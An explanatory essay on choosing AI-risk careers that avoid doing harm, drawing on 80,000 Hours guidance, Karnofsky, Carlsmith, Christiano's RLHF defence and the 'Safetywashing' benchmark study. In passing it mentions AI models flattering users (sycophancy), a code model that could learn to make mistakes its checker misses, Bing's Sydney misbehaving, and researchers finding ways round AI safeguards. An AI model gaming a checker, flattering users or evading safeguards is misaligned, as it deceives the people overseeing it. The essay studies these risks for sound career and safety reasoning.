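# Choosing an AI risk career with a low chance of doing harm

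## How work on AI risk can make things worse

Many people work to reduce the risk that advanced AI systems will escape human control, or that someone will use them to build weapons or seize power. They do safety research, protect AI companies from theft, test new models or advise governments. Any of these jobs can also increase the risk, and career advisers and AI researchers have proposed rules to make that less likely.

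Suppose a security engineer has three job offers. The first is from a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. She would protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The second is from an outside evaluator, a nonprofit like METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. The third is from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which would pay her less than the company would. She wants to know which job is least likely to do harm, rather than which would do the most good.

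Someone's work on AI risk makes things worse if the outcome would have been better without them, even if the work's direct effect is good. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't, because someone seems to have taken charge. Although the student visibly helped, the patient may be worse off than if the student hadn't stepped in.

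An effort to reduce AI risk backfires when it leaves the risk higher than it would have been without the effort. The sign of a role is whether its total effect is good or bad, compared with what would have happened without it. A role is robustly positive if its total effect is good under most plausible assumptions about AI, not only those its holder favours. The company's offer would pass that test only if the engineer's work looked good both to people who trust the company and to most of those who don't.

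People in the field use "capabilities work" to mean work that makes AI systems able to do more or makes them cheaper to build. A researcher who finds a more efficient way to train a large model is doing capabilities work, while an engineer who secures the finished model mostly isn't, although people in the field disagree about what counts.

### Useless, risky and harmful jobs

People who call a job "risky" may mean that it will achieve nothing, that it could do either a lot of good or a lot of harm, or that it does harm on balance. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose we could score every outcome by how much it lowers the danger from AI, with a negative score if it raises the danger.

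Work that usually helps can still be harmful on average. Suppose a tester's work has a 90% chance of helping a little (+1) and a 10% chance of persuading a company to release a dangerous model (−20). Her average is −1.1. A lobbyist with a 60% chance of getting a good law (+10) and a 40% chance of getting a bad one (−10) is more likely to do harm, but averages +2. An engineer who spends three years writing security policies that nobody follows scores zero.

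80,000 Hours treats colleagues' objection that "this won't achieve much" as a weak reason to drop a project, especially if they haven't thought about it for long. But it advises stopping if a significant minority of informed people think the project will do serious harm.

The most common result of work on AI risk is probably that it makes no difference. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, thinks it overwhelmingly likely that almost any given piece of safety work won't matter in the end. But useless work still uses up a salary and a manager's time, and it may lead other people to think that somebody is already handling the problem.

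### Six routes to harm

Most of the ways in which work on AI risk could backfire fall under six headings.

1. Faster AI progress. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time people have to make it safe. Researchers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models behave as intended. It has helped them control models and has arguably sped up the whole field, as the staff concede in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The usual name for this side effect is a capabilities externality.
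2. False reassurance. One of the researchers in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* warns that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous, for example if it leads a company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back. A cruder version is safety-washing, where someone presents a product or company as safer than the evidence supports.
3. Leaked dangerous information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a group of vaccine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are everywhere. Bostrom's name for the underlying problem is the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several people can act alone, the one who most overrates the action decides that it happens.
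4. Political backlash. For a while many people in AI safety wanted governments to license AI developers. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that if the company had campaigned for this, it would have got no licensing law and would have lost a great deal of credibility. (That is a guess, and one that suits his employer.)
5. Concentration of power. A technique that makes an AI system reliably obey its operators will also work for operators who want to take over a country.
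6. Crowding out better people or projects. When 80,000 Hours announced that it would research careers, it delayed similar projects by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. The organisation tells this story against itself.

Each of the engineer's offers could lead her to do harm in a different way. At the evaluator, she should worry about false reassurance, since a company would like to show regulators a clean test result. At the government institute, she might help write security rules so strict that only two or three companies can meet them. Such rules could make theft less likely but also leave those companies with a lot of power.

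Karnofsky thinks that when safety staff leave, AI companies tend to move capabilities staff into the empty safety jobs. If so, a newcomer who takes a safety job may free somebody else to keep doing capabilities work. It's unclear whether this holds for security staff, whose skills a capabilities researcher may not have.

Work that reduces one AI risk can also increase another. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape control will usually want fewer AI projects and tighter rules for them, while someone who mainly fears a human power grab will want many projects, so that nobody gets a decisive lead. Wiblin and Karnofsky discuss this conflict as unsolved, and Karnofsky thinks progress on one danger can often make the other worse.

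He goes further than most advisers. He says that a person who took over the world might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering on purpose, and that techniques for keeping AI under human control might keep the wrong people in charge. Others add that AI systems might have interests of their own, which strict control would harm. These worries are speculative, but they apply even to work that achieves its goals.

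80,000 Hours also lists six ways that any attempt to do good can cause harm: bad judgement, damage to a field's reputation, diverting money and staff from better projects, early choices that become hard to undo, crowding out, and the difficulty of coordinating more people. Much of this list explains how the harms above come about. The organisation's own history shows how an early choice can be hard to undo. In its first years it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary, and this easily attracted publicity. 80,000 Hours later changed its mind and issued several statements saying so, but many people still thought earning to give was its main advice. A hasty safety standard for AI could be similarly hard to replace.

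Some causes are easier to damage than others. 80,000 Hours regards global health as fairly safe, because the field is large and respected and people can often measure success. It suggests that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting rivals to cooperate. Part of this has probably changed, since AI risk is now less obscure. *What should you do next?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes AI as gaining importance to the public faster than any other issue, with opinion not yet split along party lines. But success is no easier to measure, and a clumsy campaign now has a much bigger audience.

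### Who gives the advice, and what they stand to gain

Much of the written guidance comes from 80,000 Hours, which also advises people one to one and runs a job board. It says that a job at a frontier AI company may be the most useful one available to some readers, but that some roles there might be extremely harmful. The organisation based this guidance on three surveys of people it considers experts, last revised it substantially in August 2024, and warns that it may go out of date quickly. More recently, it has told the companies' staff that they have rare influence which may soon disappear. One of its examples is Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

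80,000 Hours asked 22 people about capabilities work for an anonymous survey, and 11 answered. The respondents range from a researcher who sees no plan for stopping advanced AI from destroying the world to one who thinks effective altruists worry too much about speeding AI up. Anonymity lets people criticise their employers, or their friends' employers, but it also prevents readers from checking who pays them. With 11 hand-picked respondents, the survey can show that informed people disagree, but not how common each view is among them.

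The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* flatly rejects jobs at the leading AI companies. It argues that nobody knows at what point models become catastrophically dangerous, that the companies put most of their resources into building AI rather than aligning it, and that one more researcher won't change the odds much.

Then there is Karnofsky himself. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, sat on OpenAI's board for four years and joined Anthropic in 2025. While he was still running the foundation he drew up a list of jobs that he wanted more people to take:

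- research and engineering on AI safety, including research on how dangerous AI might become
- information security
- other jobs at AI companies
- jobs in government and at think tanks that advise it
- jobs in politics, such as campaign work
- forecasting
- helping other people to learn about the problem and find useful work
- projects that barely existed yet, such as writing safety standards, auditing companies against them, or educating company board members

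He didn't recommend all of these with equal confidence. He called the general jobs at AI companies debatable and thought it reasonable to believe they do more harm than good. He also advised against rushing into a job that fits badly and against treating work on AI risk as a heroic emergency.

Karnofsky has large conflicts of interest and doesn't hide them. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and is its president, as she was when he wrote the list, and 80,000 Hours discloses that she owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Wiblin put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky replied that the concern was legitimate, that he doesn't care about money, and that people should examine his arguments rather than take his word for it. Wiblin answered that outsiders often lack the information to do this. That seems right, because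 even a reader who can check an argument about how theft works can't easily check whether Anthropic's leaders will behave well under pressure.

Money also connects the advisers. 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, according to its *Our donors*, and more than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that Karnofsky co-founded. This funding may become more closely tied to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, which would make many of their staff rich, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely main channel for their donations. According to The Next Web, money for this kind of philanthropy comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or the firms themselves give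 it.

These ties matter most for the claim that a careful company can reduce risk by staying at the frontier, because that conclusion suits the advisers' funders. They matter much less for advice to go into forecasting. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to avoid most jobs at frontier companies unless they really trust the leadership. That warning goes against the interest one might suspect 80,000 Hours of having, which is some reason to take it seriously.

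### The rules

The advisers disagree about a lot, but the precautions they suggest come down to a few rules:

- Rule out any job that might do very great harm, then pick the most useful of those that remain.
- Avoid work whose main effect is to speed up AI progress.
- Prefer information security, which makes it harder for anyone to steal or sabotage powerful models.
- Prefer forecasting and measurement, which can help other people see what is coming.
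- Prefer jobs that test and check AI companies from outside.
- In government, policy and advocacy, learn from experienced people first, and don't go it alone when many of them think a plan is harmful.
- Stay able to leave, with savings and friends that don't depend on the employer.
- Favour work that looks good on many different views of AI over work that looks good on only one.

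## How to compare the risk of harm in two jobs

The engineer can compare her offers in five steps:

1. Name the ways in which each job could do harm.
2. Estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Compare that with what would happen if she turned the job down.
4. Find informed people who disagree with her, and ask why.
5. Check whether anyone could undo the harm.

For the first step, she needs a sentence that describes how the harm would come about, such as "I might approve a test that missed something, and the company might release the model because of it," rather than a general unease about AI companies. She can put a rough probability on that sentence, and a critic can tell her what is wrong with it.

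The critic's reason for objecting matters in the fourth step. A critic who opposes all work at frontier AI companies will object to the security post whatever she would do in it. She learns more about this particular job from a critic who says that the last two heads of security resigned because nobody carried out their plans. 80,000 Hours suggests giving more weight to people who have judged similar cases well than to people with impressive credentials.

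The fifth step separates jobs that otherwise look alike. If she comes to think that a job is harmful, she can resign, which limits the harm she does from then on, but she can't take back a description of a security flaw she has already published.

Joe Carlsmith works through much of this comparison in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. After nearly seven years at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic to help decide what character and principles its AI model, Claude, should have. He worries that Anthropic may intensify the race between companies, that it already employs too many of the field's safety researchers, and that people may trust it more than they should because he works there. He also compares the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the industry without it.

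Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm on average, but is less sure of this than he would like to be. He judges his own effect separately from the company's. He knows people doing what he considers good safety work at organisations he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. To protect his freedom to speak, he agreed in advance that Anthropic would have to approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he could write about anything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

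He gives no probabilities, though, and he doesn't compare the job with others he could have taken, even though he says a lot of his uncertainty is about that comparison. For somebody with two offers, the comparison would have been the most useful part.

### A calculation with two jobs

Suppose two jobs can each turn out in only two ways, scored as before. Job A, which might be leading a new campaign for an AI law, has a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −8. Job B, which might be a testing role on an experienced team, has an 80% chance of +3 and a 20% chance of −1.

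A job's expected value is its average result, found by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the products. For job A that is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, and for job B it is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, so A looks better. The table shows the results if these estimates are too optimistic.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Chance of success ten points lower | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Bad outcome twice as bad | −0.4 | 2.0 |
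| Good outcome half as good | −0.2 | 1.0 |

Any of these mistakes puts B ahead, and two of them make A harmful on average. Job A is more sensitive to the probabilities because its good and bad outcomes are 18 points apart, while job B's are only 4 apart. If she has overestimated the chance of success in both jobs by a little over four percentage points, A falls behind B, and nobody can predict the success of a political campaign that precisely. An error of about 16 percentage points would make A harmful on average, while B would stay beneficial on average until the error reached 55 percentage points.

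This reasoning applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome. She would take job A if she trusted her estimates, but she has reason to expect them to be too high. 80,000 Hours points out that the option a person ranks first is probably not as good as it seems, because overestimating an option can put it at the top. This effect is larger when the estimates are more uncertain, as they are for job A.

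A big upside also makes a job sensitive to mistakes. A job that could bring +17 or −1 would lose as much as job A from a ten-point error in her estimate of its chances. But it couldn't average worse than −1 however badly she had misjudged them, so a small downside protects people who overrate their own work.

Some people doubt that probabilities like these mean anything, but writing them down does at least show which guesses the decision depends on.

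### If somebody else would take the job

The third step is the hardest, because it depends on what the employer would do next. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't become a surgeon, somebody else would probably have done many of them, so her career probably saves fewer than 100 extra lives, and fewer still if she is easy to replace.

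People use the argument that someone else would do the job anyway to excuse harmful jobs and to dismiss useful ones. 80,000 Hours once used it to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs, and sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect is typically close to zero. The organisation later apologised, partly because it feared it had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

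It now gives replaceability little weight. A person's real effect is smaller than it looks if someone else would have done the job anyway, but it's unclear how much smaller, and even half of a great harm is serious. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. If it does, that person is no longer free to take some other job, and the effects of that are hard to trace. There is also a moral objection, since it's wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them.

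80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to frontier AI companies. It takes their high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talented people. If they are, one more recruit means more work gets done. A job offer is also some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, which would increase the harm if the work is harmful.

How much better the best applicant is than the runner-up depends on how ability varies. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* uses a spreadsheet to simulate random applicants. If ability follows a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two shrinks as more people apply and settles at around 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people differ). If ability is distributed more like income, with a few people far above the rest, the gap can grow as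 more people apply. In that case, the top candidate for a job with a thousand applicants could be very hard to replace.

That is only a model, and its author doesn't know which distribution fits real jobs. He also notes that employers misjudge applicants, which narrows the gap. And when an organisation hires ten people at once, he notes, the tenth-best and eleventh-best applicants differ much less than the best and second-best.

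The model also measures only productivity. Suppose the engineer is the employer's first choice for a job approving safety tests, and the next candidate is less careful. She would wrongly approve a dangerous AI model 5% of the time, and he would 15% of the time. If each mistake scores −20, the expected harm is 1 point if she takes the job and 3 if he does. By accepting, she prevents 2 points of expected harm, even though she may still make a terrible mistake. By the same calculation, she should decline if he is the more careful one.

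The argument that a candidate would be more careful than whoever else took the job is better than "someone else would do it anyway", but it's also easier to abuse, since most people probably think they are more careful than the competition. It holds only if the job leaves her some choice about the harmful part and she has some evidence about the other candidate. If she approves safety tests, she can refuse to sign off, but if her task is to make training cheaper, she makes it cheaper however careful she is. To learn about the other candidate, she could ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggests, or ask who held the post before. If she learns nothing, she should assume that the next person would be about as careful as she is.

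### When one person can act alone

Disagreement matters most where the unilateralist's curse applies. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse with a simple model. Several people who want only the common good consider the same action. Each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is positive. The action happens if even one of them acts.

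Suppose the action is really worth −1, and the errors in people's estimates of its value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. If ten people judge independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.841^10, or about 18%. So there is an 82% chance that at least one of them goes ahead, even though nobody in the model is biased towards action.

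One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The paper suggests several remedies. People can share their information and reasons before anyone acts, although this doesn't help if the information is itself the danger. They can require a higher estimate before acting when others could also act. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, two people do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people do best if each acts only on an estimate above about 1. They can also take a majority vote, and if the ten people above did so, the harmful action would go ahead only about once in 500 times.

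Letting any one person veto the action would be a mistake, because the curse also works in reverse. If an action is worth +1 and any of the ten people can block it, there is an 82% chance that someone will. Two speakers at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, preferred a majority vote to unanimity for this reason. 80,000 Hours' rule of stopping when a significant minority expects serious harm falls between the two. If three out of ten people count as a significant minority, and each person objects to any action they judge to be worth less than zero, the rule would stop almost every action worth −1 and about a fifth of those worth +1. Losing that many good actions seems acceptable only when the possible harm is much larger than the possible good.

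Some decisions in an AI risk career fit this model well. A researcher who finds a way round an AI system's safeguards can publish it, even if many colleagues have found the same thing and kept quiet. Anyone with a little money can start a public campaign or found an organisation that claims to speak for AI safety. If nobody has done one of these things yet, it may be because several people have considered it and decided against it.

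Accepting an existing post usually doesn't fit the model. The post exists regardless of the engineer's optimism, because the employer has already decided that the work should happen. If she declines, it will probably appoint someone else. But she will meet a related problem when she asks the company's staff for advice, since most people who thought badly of the company didn't join it. Once she has the job, she may also face decisions that do fit the model, such as whether to leak a document.

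The model also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If nine of the ten took their opinion from the same well-known researcher, their nine opinions are little more evidence than one. She should find out how her advisers reached their views before she counts how many agree.

### Seven precautions

80,000 Hours recommends seven ways to reduce the chance of doing harm by accident:

1. Rule out any option that might do very great harm, as in the first rule listed earlier. If an option could do both great good and great harm, the case for it depends on getting the details right. Sometimes this doesn't work, because the most promising options are also the most dangerous.
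2. Don't chase one goal too aggressively. When British hospitals faced penalties for keeping patients waiting more than four hours, some asked ambulances to drive more slowly. An AI tester whose employer counts finished reports will be tempted to hurry in much the same way.
3. Be humble. 80,000 Hours distinguishes what seems best to someone from what they believe after taking other people's views into account. It says to form and share the first kind of view, but to act on the second when much is at stake.
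4. Learn the field before leading anything in it. It suggests one to three years of work first, and longer in very technical areas, but allows exceptions in an emergency such as Covid.
5. Be honest and cooperative, especially when a lie seems to serve the greater good. If one campaigner lies, people will trust the others less.
6. Match the project to your abilities. A few student events need little checking, while a campaign to change government policy needs a lot. Successful people also hear less criticism, so they may have to appoint colleagues who will stand up to them.
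7. Avoid steps that are hard to reverse, such as a big media campaign or very fast hiring. Undoing fast growth means dismissing people.

Most of this advice is for people who run projects. Someone who joins an established team gets some of these protections from her employer, because a manager will check her work and more experienced colleagues can warn her about mistakes others have made. That counts in favour of a junior post at the UK institute over founding a new evaluator, even if the founder would have far more influence. The first and last precautions apply to almost any choice between jobs, and both favour job B in the calculation.

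The list is based mostly on argument and on 80,000 Hours' own mistakes, not on evidence that people who follow it do less harm. It's still sensible, and most of it requires little sacrifice. The exceptions are the first and fourth items, which can keep a capable person out of an important job for years.

### Too much caution

80,000 Hours worries that cautious people, who need this advice least, will be the most likely to follow it. A reckless founder may never read it, or may decide it's meant for somebody else. If careful people then turn down risky jobs, those jobs will go to less careful people.

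The two-job calculation can mislead a cautious person in the same way. Suppose job A has a 60% chance of success, but she habitually underrates herself and estimates 50%. She then reads that people tend to be overconfident, and lowers her estimate to 40%. She now values the job at −0.8 and turns it down, although it is worth 2.8. The same two reductions would lower her value for job B to 1.4, so she would still accept it.

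The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to guarding against lone action. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty to friends, fear of punishment, and the loss of funding or promotion. It says an extra rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress, so people who want to stop a project should have to name the specific harm they expect. Some readers replied that the past is a poor guide because new technologies can do irreversible harm.

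Bostrom and colleagues concede a good deal of this. They say it isn't clear that their principle would have improved history, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right better than those who did damage, or that such a vote should include outsiders. The second suggestion weakens the principle somewhat, since a person who wants to act can usually find a group that would approve.

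Both sides cite Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who found in 1847 that hand-washing saved patients' lives. The essay counts him among the people who did good by acting alone. 80,000 Hours uses him as a warning because he communicated badly and quarrelled with his colleagues. They demoted him and stopped washing their hands, and thousands of patients died in the decades before others proved him right. He was right to act, and he would have saved more people if he had been easier to work with.

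The unilateralist's curse is usually a poor reason to turn down an existing job, and that decision should usually rest on the ordinary estimate of benefits and harms. The curse is a strong reason to wait before publishing something dangerous, though. The speakers at EA Global also thought that people who coordinate well with others and watch for hidden harms should usually go ahead with their projects.

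The engineer needs to know whether she tends to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. She could look up her predictions for her last few projects and compare them with what happened. If the projects usually went better than she expected, she shouldn't take ten points off.

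## Avoiding work that advances AI capabilities

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises people who want to reduce AI risk not to take a job if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change all of society. It thinks this rule is reasonable until somebody works out how to build such AI safely. The rule applies to many people who never train a model. Someone who sells a frontier company's products or raises money for it helps it grow, and a bigger company can build more powerful AI sooner.

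Some work that advances AI capabilities may still be worth doing. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often speeds AI up a little because people will pay for a model that does what they want. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of this research still lowers the risk on balance. It also accepts that an unusually responsible company might reduce the danger by moving faster than careless ones, though this depends on such a company existing. Some people think nobody should speed AI up at all until there is a plan for making it safe.

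As advertised, none of the three jobs the engineer has been offered breaks the rule, but she may end up doing a different job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs apply for other roles. If her company asks her after a year to make its training computers run faster, she will be doing capabilities work, regardless of her job title.

### Why speed matters

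Faster AI progress leaves less time for safety research and new laws, and hiring more people can't always make up for that, because some problems have steps that must be done in order. A respondent in the anonymous survey by 80,000 Hours gives an example involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has only five years between the first AGI and a disaster. Researchers can do half the work in those five years, so they need ten years before AGI arrives to do the other half. If AGI arrives after nine years, they run out of time with a twentieth of the problem unsolved.

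The numbers are made up, and the example only works if people spend the earlier years on the right problem, which is hard to identify in advance. Another respondent thinks an earlier arrival would give people who worry about AI less time to reach senior positions, but might also mean that fewer companies could build AGI when it matters most.

Speeding up one company can also speed up others, because advances leak and rivals race to match them. But companies compete for the same chips and staff, so one company's gains come partly at the expense of others.

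### Eleven answers

Three of the survey's numbered respondents, Experts 3, 5 and 9, oppose almost all capabilities work. Expert 5 objects most to publishing advances, releasing models openly and making AI look profitable, but would accept a job at a company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research secret. Expert 3 advises against advancing capabilities, but says that anyone who has to should do it in private. Expert 9 calls it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI so that a friendlier company develops advanced AI first.

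Experts 1, 4 and 10 would accept such a job as training, with precautions. Expert 1 thinks a junior engineer's new skills probably do more good than her work does harm. Expert 4 agrees only if she keeps friends who worry about AI, since colleagues can change her views without giving her good arguments. Expert 10 wants her to stay able to leave, and to spend about 95% of her working time doing the job well and the rest speaking up.

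Expert 1 warns against some senior jobs, such as raising money or generating publicity for an AI company, because they speed AI up a lot and teach little that is useful for safety. Expert 4 favours a senior job only for somebody who plans to use it to argue for safety inside the company, and thinks a junior employee shouldn't take a job for that reason. Both could be right, since junior staff mostly learn and senior staff have more influence.

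Experts 2, 6 and 7 would judge each project separately, although Expert 7 is sceptical by default. Expert 11 cares most about whether the leading companies can trust each other, and would accept capabilities work from someone who noticeably improves that trust. Expert 11's example of a big enough improvement is a 1% reduction, achieved without deceiving anyone, in one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. It's hard to see how anybody could measure this, but Expert 11 says that people who can't judge whether they are having such an effect should probably stay out of capabilities research.

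Expert 8 mostly rejects the distinction between safety and capabilities. Studying what happens inside a model, or making it reliable in unfamiliar situations, could advance either one. Expert 8 also expects important safety ideas to come from fields that now look like capabilities research. If so, people who avoid those fields will miss these ideas.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm it does to bring AGI a month closer. Expert 3 thinks the time before AGI is already too short. Expert 8 thinks that bringing AGI closer "today" does little harm to safety compared with the benefit of having well-placed people in the period just before it arrives. But 80,000 Hours used these answers in a guide first published in June 2023, so "today" is now more than three years ago. Even someone who agreed with Expert 8 then should probably consider the loss of a month more harmful now.

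### Six questions about one project

Expert 6 thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is good, and suggests asking six questions instead. A researcher at a frontier company might, for example, want to train an AI model to find mistakes in code that another model wrote.

1. Does the project bring AGI closer directly? Expert 6 worries most about cheaper ways to train large models that understand the world. This project isn't one, but the company could use the checker's verdicts to train a better programmer.
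2. Does it encourage other people to speed up? An impressive public demonstration might lead rivals to invest more. It might also attract people to safety research.
3. Does it change how suddenly powerful AI arrives? One project of this size hardly matters here.
4. Does it change the risk that AI will pursue goals nobody intended? Catching bad code should lower that risk, unless the programming model learns to make mistakes that the checker misses.
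5. Does it help alignment research? This is the main reason to do it, because people will need help to supervise AI systems that write more code than anyone can read.
6. How will the company use and publish the results? It could describe the mistakes that the checker misses and keep the training method private. Expert 6 warns that such limits break easily and also withhold the method from other safety researchers.

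Expert 6 would tell the researcher to discuss the project with other people first, and would expect most of these discussions to end in a decision to go ahead. A single project that isn't trying to speed up AI will probably speed it up very little compared with the many projects that are. If the project were only meant to make the company's programming model more competitive, the fifth answer would be much weaker. Even when the researcher would learn a lot, Expert 6 advises against direct work on the obstacles to AGI that has neither a clear benefit for alignment nor careful limits on its use.

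Expert 6 is much less worried about student projects, most of which don't matter very much, and about most academic research. The six questions aren't weighted, so two people could agree on every answer and still disagree about the project. When they disagree on an answer, though, they can use the questions to identify which one.

### A safety technique that helped to sell AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known borderline case. People rate a model's answers, a second model is trained to predict those ratings, and the first is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. This makes the first model easier to control, but also much easier to sell.

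Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He says researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study how it fails, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, use many of the same parts. He expects safety researchers to cause only a small part of AI progress, since there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up. He also thinks other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important.

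Long after publishing *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano added a footnote guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who sped up AI the most, though not one of the top ten. He thinks it made progress a few tenths of a percent faster and brought powerful AI a few days closer. But he doesn't think a week's delay was very valuable in 2018, because so few people were working on AI risk then.

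One of his readers thought the effect was far bigger, crediting RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's success and ChatGPT with adding about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could easily talk to it, and that training it on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. They turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, and the reader guessed eight to sixteen. If RLHF deserves half the credit, the reader's guess implies that RLHF brought AGI four to eight weeks closer.

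Nobody can check these guesses against a world without RLHF. The closest thing to a test was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which some readers believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. The critic thought Sydney behaved too badly to be a viable product, which would mean RLHF mattered a lot. Others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding AI up if they wouldn't have. He answers that developing something sooner matters even if it was bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but it weakens his defence, because if starting on RLHF earlier gave safety researchers more time to study it, it also let companies start selling it sooner.

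*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, warns that a small early advance can have large effects later, because AI progress is roughly exponential for a while. This is only partly true. If AI ability doubles every year and a discovery adds 5% to it today, the extra ability keeps growing, but every later milestone arrives only about 26 days sooner. The time saved grows only if the discovery also makes later progress faster, for example by attracting investors. RLHF helped make ChatGPT, which did attract investors, so Conjecture's worry applies better to RLHF than to an obscure technical improvement.

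The scientist Michael Nielsen has a more basic objection. He criticised Christiano's essay in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), and in *ASI existential risk* (2025) he argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the main danger is the power that a superintelligent AI would give people, including the ability to make terrible weapons more easily, and that this danger would remain even if the AI always obeyed its user.

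Christiano's defence of his early work is plausible if losing a week in 2018 mattered as little as he thinks. It's a poor defence of a similar job now, because many more people would use an extra week to reduce the risk and RLHF is no longer new. He also says that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that researchers should be able to name an important failure they are trying to fix.

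### When a safety score measures capability

A researcher can also do capabilities work without realising it, because a test with "safety" in its name may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such tests. They gave each model a capability score, which was a weighted combination of its results on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They chose the weights using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results.

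They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
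| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

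For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they studied were strongly correlated with general capability. More capable models did better on tests of ethics knowledge, but they also flattered users more and did better on tests of weapons knowledge.

Even two measures of the same property could give very different results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20.1%.

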